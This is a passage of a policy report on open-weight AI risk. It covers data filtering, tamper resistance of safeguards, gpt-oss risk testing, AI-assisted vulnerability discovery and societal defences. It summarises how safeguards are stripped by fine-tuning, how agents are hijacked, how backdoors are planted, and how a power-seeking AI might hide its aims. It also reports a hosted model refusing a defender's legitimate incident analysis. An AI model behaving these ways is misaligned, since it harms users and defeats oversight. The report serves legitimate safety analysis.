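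This strategy can work only if users care more about capability and price than about avoiding safeguards, and if the safeguards survive when users modify the model. Publishing the model must also add little dangerous capability to what is already freely available. This last condition conflicts with the strategy's aim, because a model that beats every other free model will usually be better at dangerous tasks too. A developer can avoid the conflict only by building a model that is better in general but no better at dangerous tasks such as making pathogens.

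### Two proposals for American open models

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so the strategy's American supporters want the United States to compete. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that a US ban on open models would leave the rest of the world with more dangerous ones. He thinks the United States is well placed to make safer models because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity.

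Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery. Some federal agencies would favour secure American open models over closed ones, and closed laboratories could sell the right to distil their models to open developers. He also expects China to take American proposals for shared safety standards more seriously if the standards would bind American open models too.

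The leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring them, in return, to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The institute says many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. It admits that few models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and also safe to publish without threatening the laboratories' intellectual property.

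Timing narrows this range further. Because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, a laboratory that published only year-old models would usually offer something weaker than the open models already available. Publishing sooner would make the model more competitive but leave less time for testing and preparing defences.

Both proposals also assume that a developer can gain a lead among open models by spending more. That is plausible under weak decoupling. Under intermediate decoupling, which remains hypothetical, a developer with a modest budget could match the safest model's capabilities and leave out its safeguards.

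The independent evaluation may be hard to arrange. In August, Tech Brew reported that the White House's new framework for testing models before release covered only closed ones. It suggested this was likely because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes a safety review fairly ineffective. But evaluators can still test what a model can do without its safeguards, and for an open model that is more useful to know.

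### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, when the model has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists misuse better if it never learns the material.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter searched every training document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two of them, a small classifier determined whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main training text. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as the training. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered or unfiltered text and compared them on WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that is related to bioweapons but fairly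 harmless in itself.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of the test and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

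They also still lacked the harmful knowledge after the team fine-tuned them on unrelated text, while the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. This matters to companies, which could weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

Filtering failed when the team gave the models the information. They prepared 1,000 questions that were easy to answer from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well once they could read the abstract. A user could therefore get around the filter by connecting the model to a search tool, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same person could read the search results without a model. Circuit breaking kept the models from using the abstracts, but no defence worked against fine-tuning and abstracts combined.

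Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Filtering out toxic text, for example, has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer might therefore be able to publish a better general model that knows little about dangerous viruses, but nobody has shown how to do this for cyberattacks.

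Filtering may also make a model less competitive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training compute benefit even from text that developers normally discard as poor. That study looked at filtering text for quality rather than danger, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability in their filtered models. But those models were far from the frontier. Training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 250 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

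### Tamper resistance in 2026

A tamper-resistant model has safeguards that are hard to remove even for someone who has the weights. Developers of new methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test safeguards added after training, the best ones last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, attributes part of the confusion about how well safeguards work to researchers using different attacks and measures. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that users can make.

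Work on the main training stage looks more promising. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models then needed 7,000 times more compute to learn medicine, and the effect grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. While training on the remaining text, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. The last column is a calculation that assumes an H100 running at 40% utilisation.

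| Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed (tokens) | Computing time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.5 seconds |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 2.3 seconds |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 3.6 seconds |
| Filtering and suppression during training | 2.09 million | 32 seconds |

Suppression was about 20 times as effective as filtering documents, but having to retrain the model for half a minute on one chip wouldn't stop anyone. Larger models would take longer to retrain. Even with 20 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used, eight H100s would retrain a model the size of theirs in less than a day.

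The text may be the scarcer resource. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This supports Bloomfield and colleagues' argument that data controls would make open models safer to publish.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute even the result in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form that gives the same answers but learns at a different speed. After a short round of fine-tuning, the rewritten model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form. On new questions, rewriting the weights reduced the filtered model's gap with the unfiltered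 model from about 15 percentage points to six.

Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering training data may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Their test used 293 steps of fine-tuning, while the original test used up to 10,000, so it doesn't show what happens in a longer attack. But developers can't yet guarantee that fine-tuning won't teach a model what was filtered out of its training data.

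### Which users would switch

Ordinary users seem to move to models that offer better value. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, and it attributes China's success largely to price. A safer model that was cheaper or more capable could probably win back many of these users, although nobody has tested this.

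If they switched, there might be far fewer accidents. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked (made to follow instructions planted by an outsider) than agents built on two leading American closed models. If 80% of the users of a model like DeepSeek's switched to an open model as resistant as those closed models, hijackings would fall by about 73%.

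Deliberate misuse wouldn't fall in the same way. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one unsafe model, and can keep using it no matter how popular the safer one becomes. Displacement might still help over time if developers of riskier models lost customers and stopped publishing, because criminals would have to rely on ageing models. But an old model can be good enough for a fixed task, such as breaking into computers that nobody updates. Under strong decoupling, a malicious group could also train its own model.

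The strategy could do more about hidden backdoors. The Manhattan Institute cites research showing that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant one. Help Net Security describes another study in which researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. There is no public evidence that a government has put a backdoor in a Chinese model. However, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned unrelated, politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet.

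A developer could earn more trust by publishing its training data and letting outsiders check how it trained the model. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for proving how a model was trained, though they consider the whole field immature. A foreign government may distrust American companies for the same reasons the US government distrusts Chinese ones, so being American wouldn't be enough to earn its trust.

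The effect on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could be good or bad. Independent researchers can study open weights closely, as many did with R1, and may find problems that the developer missed. If they find something serious, however, the developer can't return every user to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

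If the strategy succeeded, many users would also depend on the same model, so one undiscovered flaw would affect all of them. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.1's successor.

### How OpenAI judged the risk of gpt-oss

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the best-documented attempt to measure what an open release adds to the capabilities of existing open models. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open model whose developer reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly raise the biological capability of open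 models. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't afford to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges.

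The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's four main tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. Training gpt-oss on hacking hardly helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

gpt-oss added little biological capability beyond that of other open models. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well. On a set of outside tests, the fine-tuned version averaged roughly three to five points more than R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that it might make a small contribution to biological risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

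METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not disclose them. METR also had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The independent evaluators that the Manhattan Institute proposes would need more authority than METR had, and outsiders would need to see the thresholds.

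### How small steps add up

An added-risk test compares a new model with those already available. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can download an equivalent. Anthropic reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it argued that eight other models could produce the code that had alarmed the US government.

Risk can build up when developers use the test repeatedly. Suppose a score of 70 on some benchmark marks a dangerous level of skill, the best free model scores 50, and a developer may publish any model that scores up to three points more than the best free one. After seven releases, the best free model could score 71, although every release had passed the test. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of this problem and said developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

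An added-risk test in 2026 compares a new model with much more capable open models than a test in August 2025 did. In the August 2025 tests, gpt-oss could not complete even an easy simulated network attack without hints. Less than a year later, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network. The two results come from different tests, so they don't measure the change precisely.

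A regulator could stop the ratchet by measuring every release against the same original baseline. In the example, a limit of three points above the original 50 would block the second release if the first had already reached 53. An absolute limit, like OpenAI's High level, would also work as long as every leading developer respected it.

Once a less careful developer exceeds the limit, however, the limit conflicts with the displacement strategy. The careful developer can keep its model private, which leaves the riskier model as the best free one, or publish a competitor that is also dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. Publishing might reduce accidents among users who keep the safeguards, but it would also give malicious users a second dangerous model and make the next release easier to justify.

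## Defence and resilience in society

Controls on chips, research, release and model design can delay a dangerous capability, but each leaves some way for it to spread. Once it spreads, the damage depends on how well people have prepared. Defences also remain useful when training needs less computing power, because repairing a software flaw protects a computer whether the attacker's model took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^21.

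### What opens and closes the adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between people learning what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI and that capability becoming widely available. In the simplest case, a closed frontier model shows a new capability and an open model matches it some months later. AISI estimates from its tests that this lag is four to seven months for hacking.

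Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone publishes an equivalent. She supports such delays as long as nobody mistakes them for a permanent barrier. The other is to start the buffer earlier through better forecasts. AI companies already test how much their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as enough warning to start preparing.

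An extra month of warning can be as useful as an extra month of delay, and it doesn't require every developer to hold back. But the warning only helps if officials believe it, and they may be reluctant to spend money on a danger that no model has yet demonstrated.

The buffer also depends on an expensive model appearing first. Under strong decoupling, there would be no such model to serve as a warning, so the buffer could end as soon as it began. Only preparations made beforehand would help, which is a reason to invest in some defences against whole classes of attack before any particular model appears.

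### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to AI from changes to the society around it. It describes five steps by which a capability leads to damage: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three and takes the available capabilities as given. The distinction comes from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for a warmer world.

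In one example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. The criminal wants to get secret documents from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the police can make punishment more likely.
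- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise fraudulent emails, flag suspicious ones automatically, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a theft. The manufacturer can plant false documents among the real ones. Governments can discourage its engineers from working for the foreign state, which may need their experience to make sense of the documents.

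None of these measures has to be very good if they work together. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from the attacks that succeed, 5% of the original damage remains. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. In practice, a skilled attacker may get past several of them in the same way. The calculation also suits frequent crimes better than catastrophes, because a company can recover from a stolen file, but remedies after a pandemic begins can save only some of the victims.

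Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they work. The last part of that cycle can be very slow. They point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Even when experts agree on a response, the responsible organisations may lack money, staff or the cooperation of other countries.

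### Early access for defenders in 2026

Software companies got a large-scale test of the adaptation buffer in April 2026. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join them.

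According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical in severity) in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

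Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, but public records also show a jump. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities published by 21 major software organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many serious ones in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch cautions that some of the increase may have come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less often. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's internal test, while GPT-5.6 Sol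 completed only 2%, even with Blue access.

Members have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. From September, OpenAI also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make their accounts harder to steal.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. It reported them to Google, which has fixed at least one. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain more control over a computer. In August it was still working with others to disclose and repair the kernel flaws.

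These programmes reach large technology companies most easily. Water companies and town councils have less use for a model that finds flaws in other companies' software, since they usually can't repair that software themselves. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Many of these organisations probably also need staff who can install updates and restore systems after an attack.

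### When closed models refused to help

Safeguards can hinder defenders during an attack, as Hugging Face discovered in July. A malicious dataset gave AI agents a way into its systems. Over a weekend, the agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion.

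Staff then tried to use Claude to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but its safeguards blocked the work because it involved large numbers of real attack commands. Staff instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the exposed credentials left the company.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Programmes like Daybreak Blue cover incident response, so they may solve the refusal problem for organisations that get approval in advance. They don't help a company that can't send its data to an outside provider.

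CBS News reports that more than 70 companies defended open weights in July, similarly arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, but GLM-5.2 is just as available to attackers. A capable open model helps defenders who lack special access and also shortens the adaptation buffer.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

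According to Anthropic, progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depends on how fast they can check, report and repair them. Its public counts for open-source software show how large the backlog has become. The security website Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
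|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. By November, Anthropic's models had also found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked by hand.

Anthropic said in May that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only bugs already patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will take. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

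Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster. Businesses using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed. The Next Web reports that Oracle now releases patches monthly instead of quarterly.

VulnCheck's critical review of the open-source effort, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports worse results. Anthropic's detailed public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, compared with 629 on its summary page, and the ledger's count rose by just 15 between early September and early November. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and accepted only six, all as minor. VulnCheck is itself a security company, but it took most of its figures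 from Anthropic's records.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers didn't have the tools yet. Anthropic's ledger marks over 1,600 findings as duplicates. If other people are independently finding the same flaws, attackers could find them too, and keeping an unpatched flaw secret protects users for less time.

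Anthropic has tried to remove one obstacle by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves more of the work to maintainers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project aims to help maintainers fix flaws as well as find them. More than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had joined when ITPro reported on it.

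Developers usually wait 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, to give maintainers time to repair it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if they miss it, attackers may learn about a flaw before anyone can fix it.

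### How many systems would still be exposed

Once a patch exists, people still have to install it. Suppose a model available only to defenders finds a flaw, the maintainer releases a patch immediately, and the share of systems without the patch halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is:

exposed share = 0.5^(t/h)

If open models catch up after four to seven months and the share of exposed systems halves every two months, 25% of systems are still exposed when attackers get the capability at four months, and 9% at seven. If the share halves every six months, the figures are 63% and 45%. Both halving times are assumptions. Some phones and browsers update within days, while the computer that controls a factory machine may run for years without an update.

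A delay before the patch exists makes the result much worse, because it uses up part of the buffer:

| Time before a patch exists | Still exposed if the share halves every 2 months (4-month lag / 7-month lag) | Still exposed if it halves every 6 months (4-month lag / 7-month lag) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 9% | 63% / 45% |
| Two weeks | 30% / 11% | 67% / 47% |
| Three months | 71% / 25% | 89% / 63% |

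Installing patches faster can reduce exposure more than extending the buffer. If a patch is available immediately and the exposed share halves every six months, extending the buffer from four months to seven reduces that share from 63% to 45%. If the share halved every three months instead, a four-month buffer would reduce it to 40%.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that attackers can't exploit a flaw until open models are as good at finding flaws as the defenders' model. A patch shows where the flaw was, and turning a known flaw into an attack is easier than discovering one. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 has already turned flaws revealed by Firefox fixes into attacks, so the useful buffer for such flaws may last only days after the patch comes out.

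Defenders need protection that doesn't depend on installing every patch in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs for detecting intruders. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that hospitals keep backup power and cities practise restarting the electricity grid.

### Defences against biological attacks

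Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to make it and infect people with it. Biological defences can target either step or limit the spread afterwards. Toner, who says she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests checks on key materials, better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster medical countermeasures. Cleaning indoor air is another defence.

All of these work regardless of how much compute the attacker's model took to train. They differ in how easily a more capable model could help someone get around them:

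| Defence | What it does | How a better model could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Lets suppliers refuse dangerous orders | By disguising a dangerous sequence |
| Early detection | Reveals an outbreak sooner | By designing a pathogen that existing tests miss |
| Protective equipment | Keeps pathogens away from the wearer | Hardly at all, if the equipment fits and people wear it |
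| Clean indoor air | Removes or kills airborne pathogens | By choosing a pathogen that spreads another way |
| Rapid countermeasures | Protect or treat people | By designing a pathogen that resists existing drugs and vaccines |

**DNA synthesis screening.** Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Because it controls access to physical materials, screening may remain effective after controls on computing power stop working. However, buyers can avoid it by finding a less careful supplier, and laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site.

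Governments have been slow to require screening. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that included screening duties, which will have no force unless the European Parliament and member states agree on the act. At the end of 2025, none of the three required every supplier to screen its orders, though the rules may have changed since.

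**Early detection.** Health agencies can test sewage, hospital patients and travellers for signs of an outbreak. Tests for particular pathogens are cheap but miss anything they weren't designed to find. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar virus, though it costs more and someone has to interpret the results. Detection saves lives only if officials act on it, so the agency that finds a new virus needs a response plan.

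**Protective equipment and clean air.** A good mask filters airborne particles whatever virus they carry, so it works against natural and engineered viruses alike. Governments have to buy masks in advance, because everyone wants them at once when an outbreak begins. Better ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light protect people who don't wear masks, and they reduce ordinary infections too. Installing them in enough buildings would take years, which is probably far longer than the warning governments would get of a dangerous new AI model.

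**Rapid countermeasures.** Toner favours vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, along with factories that can quickly increase production. The broad vaccines and drugs would help before anyone knew which pathogen an attacker had chosen, and the factories would shorten the wait for a vaccine against that specific pathogen.

Public spending on biological defence is substantial but uneven. The British government's 2023 biological security strategy cited spending of about £1.5 billion a year. The European Union gave HERA, its health emergency authority, a budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. The US government has long been a major funder of vaccine development, but in August 2025 its health department announced that it would wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to make against a new virus.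 These sums cover different activities, so they don't show which government is best prepared.

AI companies could help pay for society's defences. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) propose a global tax that would rise with an AI product's potential to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Governments could spend the revenue on monitoring and prevention, and companies could reduce their tax by building useful defensive tools. But a government would struggle to tax a foreign developer that gives its model away, and couldn't tax a small group it didn't know about.

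### When a stronger model protects against weaker ones

The offence-defence balance depends on more than who has the better model. A stronger model can protect against a weaker one only if it anticipates what the weaker model could do and people put its solution in place before the attack.

Software often meets the first condition. A model of a given ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If defenders use a stronger model to find and repair all of them, the weaker model has nothing left to exploit in that version. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview eventually to make software much safer by catching flaws before release. It considers the period before then dangerous because people are finding flaws faster than they repair them. New code brings new flaws, so developers have to repeat the search with every version.

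Many organisations don't meet the second condition, because they update their systems slowly. A defender with a much better model can lose to an attacker with a mediocre one if nobody installs the patch. This is why Bernardi and colleagues say that frontier models would shift the balance in cybersecurity towards defenders if they could find and repair flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them.

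Biology may favour attackers because human bodies can't be patched like software. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but British and American regulators didn't authorise any Covid vaccine until December. Most of the time in between went on testing and manufacturing. A stronger AI model would have helped least with the design, which was already quick. It might now speed up trials and production, but trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

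A defender may have to protect billions of people against many pathogens, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Because a pathogen spreads by itself, each week of delay in the response does more harm than the one before.

Attackers also face serious difficulties. They need materials and laboratory skill, their experiments may fail, and they may infect themselves. They also can't easily test whether a pathogen will spread among people. Biology probably favours the attacker most after a working pathogen exists, so preventing anyone from making one deserves a great deal of effort. Masks and clean air reduce this advantage somewhat, since nobody has to develop a new product after the attack begins.

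### Buffers too short for institutions

The most serious practical objection is that the buffer may run out before institutions can use it. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported in open-source software. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months, extraordinarily fast for a vaccine but longer than the recent lag between closed and open models at hacking, though the lag in biology may be different. A law that requires screening or better building ventilation can take years.

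Toner accepts much of this. She warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and there would be no lag because attackers would already have the weights. She also thinks several threats could arrive together during an economic or international crisis, and she isn't optimistic about the outcome.

Short buffers strengthen the case for defensive work that can start before a buffer begins. A government can stockpile masks, replace obsolete computers and practise emergency plans before it knows which model will be dangerous. Many of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the AI threat grew more slowly than expected. Other measures are harder to justify in advance. A town with a small budget may reasonably hesitate to replace working equipment as protection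 against an attack that might never happen.

### AI systems that seek power

Resilience may be much less effective against an AI system that pursues power for itself. As Toner notes, societies have long experience of adapting when criminals and terrorists get better tools, but they have never had to contain machines more capable than people. Such a system might search for neglected defences, attack several at once, and hide its aims until people could no longer respond.

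Defenders who depend on AI also face the risk that it is misaligned. OpenAI acknowledges this risk, as well as the risk of misuse, in models with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the Hugging Face attack came from a combination of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue now offers that same model to defenders. The attack shows that a company can lose control of the kind of system it also supplies for defence, though it doesn't show that the models were seeking power. An organisation that relied on one model to guard its networks could be helpless if that model attacked them.

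Some ordinary defences would still help against an early or limited attempt. Secure networks make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to other computers, and DNA screening applies to orders placed by an AI as well as by a person. Bernardi and colleagues also consider the danger that people gradually hand over important decisions to AI. They suggest limiting automation where the stakes are high, requiring human approval, and removing AI systems that make harmful decisions. These measures can work while people still understand what the systems are doing and have the authority to overrule them.

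## How cheap capability changes the balance of misuse, misalignment and power concentration

The number of people who have dangerous models partly determines how much a society's defences must withstand. That number rises when dangerous capabilities need less computing power. More people can then misuse a model or build one they can't control, but it becomes harder for a single company or government to dominate everyone else.

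### Misuse and the number of actors

Suppose n people or groups have a dangerous capability, and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one actor causes no catastrophe. Multiplying it by itself n times gives the chance that none of them does. If p is one in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

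| Actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

As long as the total risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. With ten times as many actors, each would have to be a tenth as dangerous to keep the total the same. If the cost of a capability fell tenfold every year, and the number of actors grew tenfold each time, ten actors would become 10,000 in three years.

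The formula's main weakness is that it uses a single term, p, for everything about an actor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) separates risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat into intent and capability. A cheap model increases its user's capability, but it doesn't make them want to kill anyone. The first ten actors might be large companies and the next 10,000 mostly students and small businesses, so the average p could fall a lot as n rises.

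An invented example shows what goes into p. Suppose 100 million people can use a capable free model, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to start a pandemic. Each has a 5% chance of obtaining the materials in a given year, a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of escaping detection. Multiplying these chances gives a p of one in 10,000, so the yearly risk from all 100 people is about 1%. If a better model doubled their chance of success in the laboratory, the risk would rise to 2%. If stricter screening of DNA orders then halved their chance of obtaining materials, the risk would fall back to 1%.

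Actors also influence one another. A widely reported attack might inspire imitators, while a failed attempt might lead the police to close the route the attacker used.

Violent groups may not need the best models. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that free models will appeal to these groups because such models run on fairly simple devices, outside the large laboratories' security practices. The added danger depends on how far such a model can make up for its user's lack of skill.

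### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

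The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four of the 77 people who had AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

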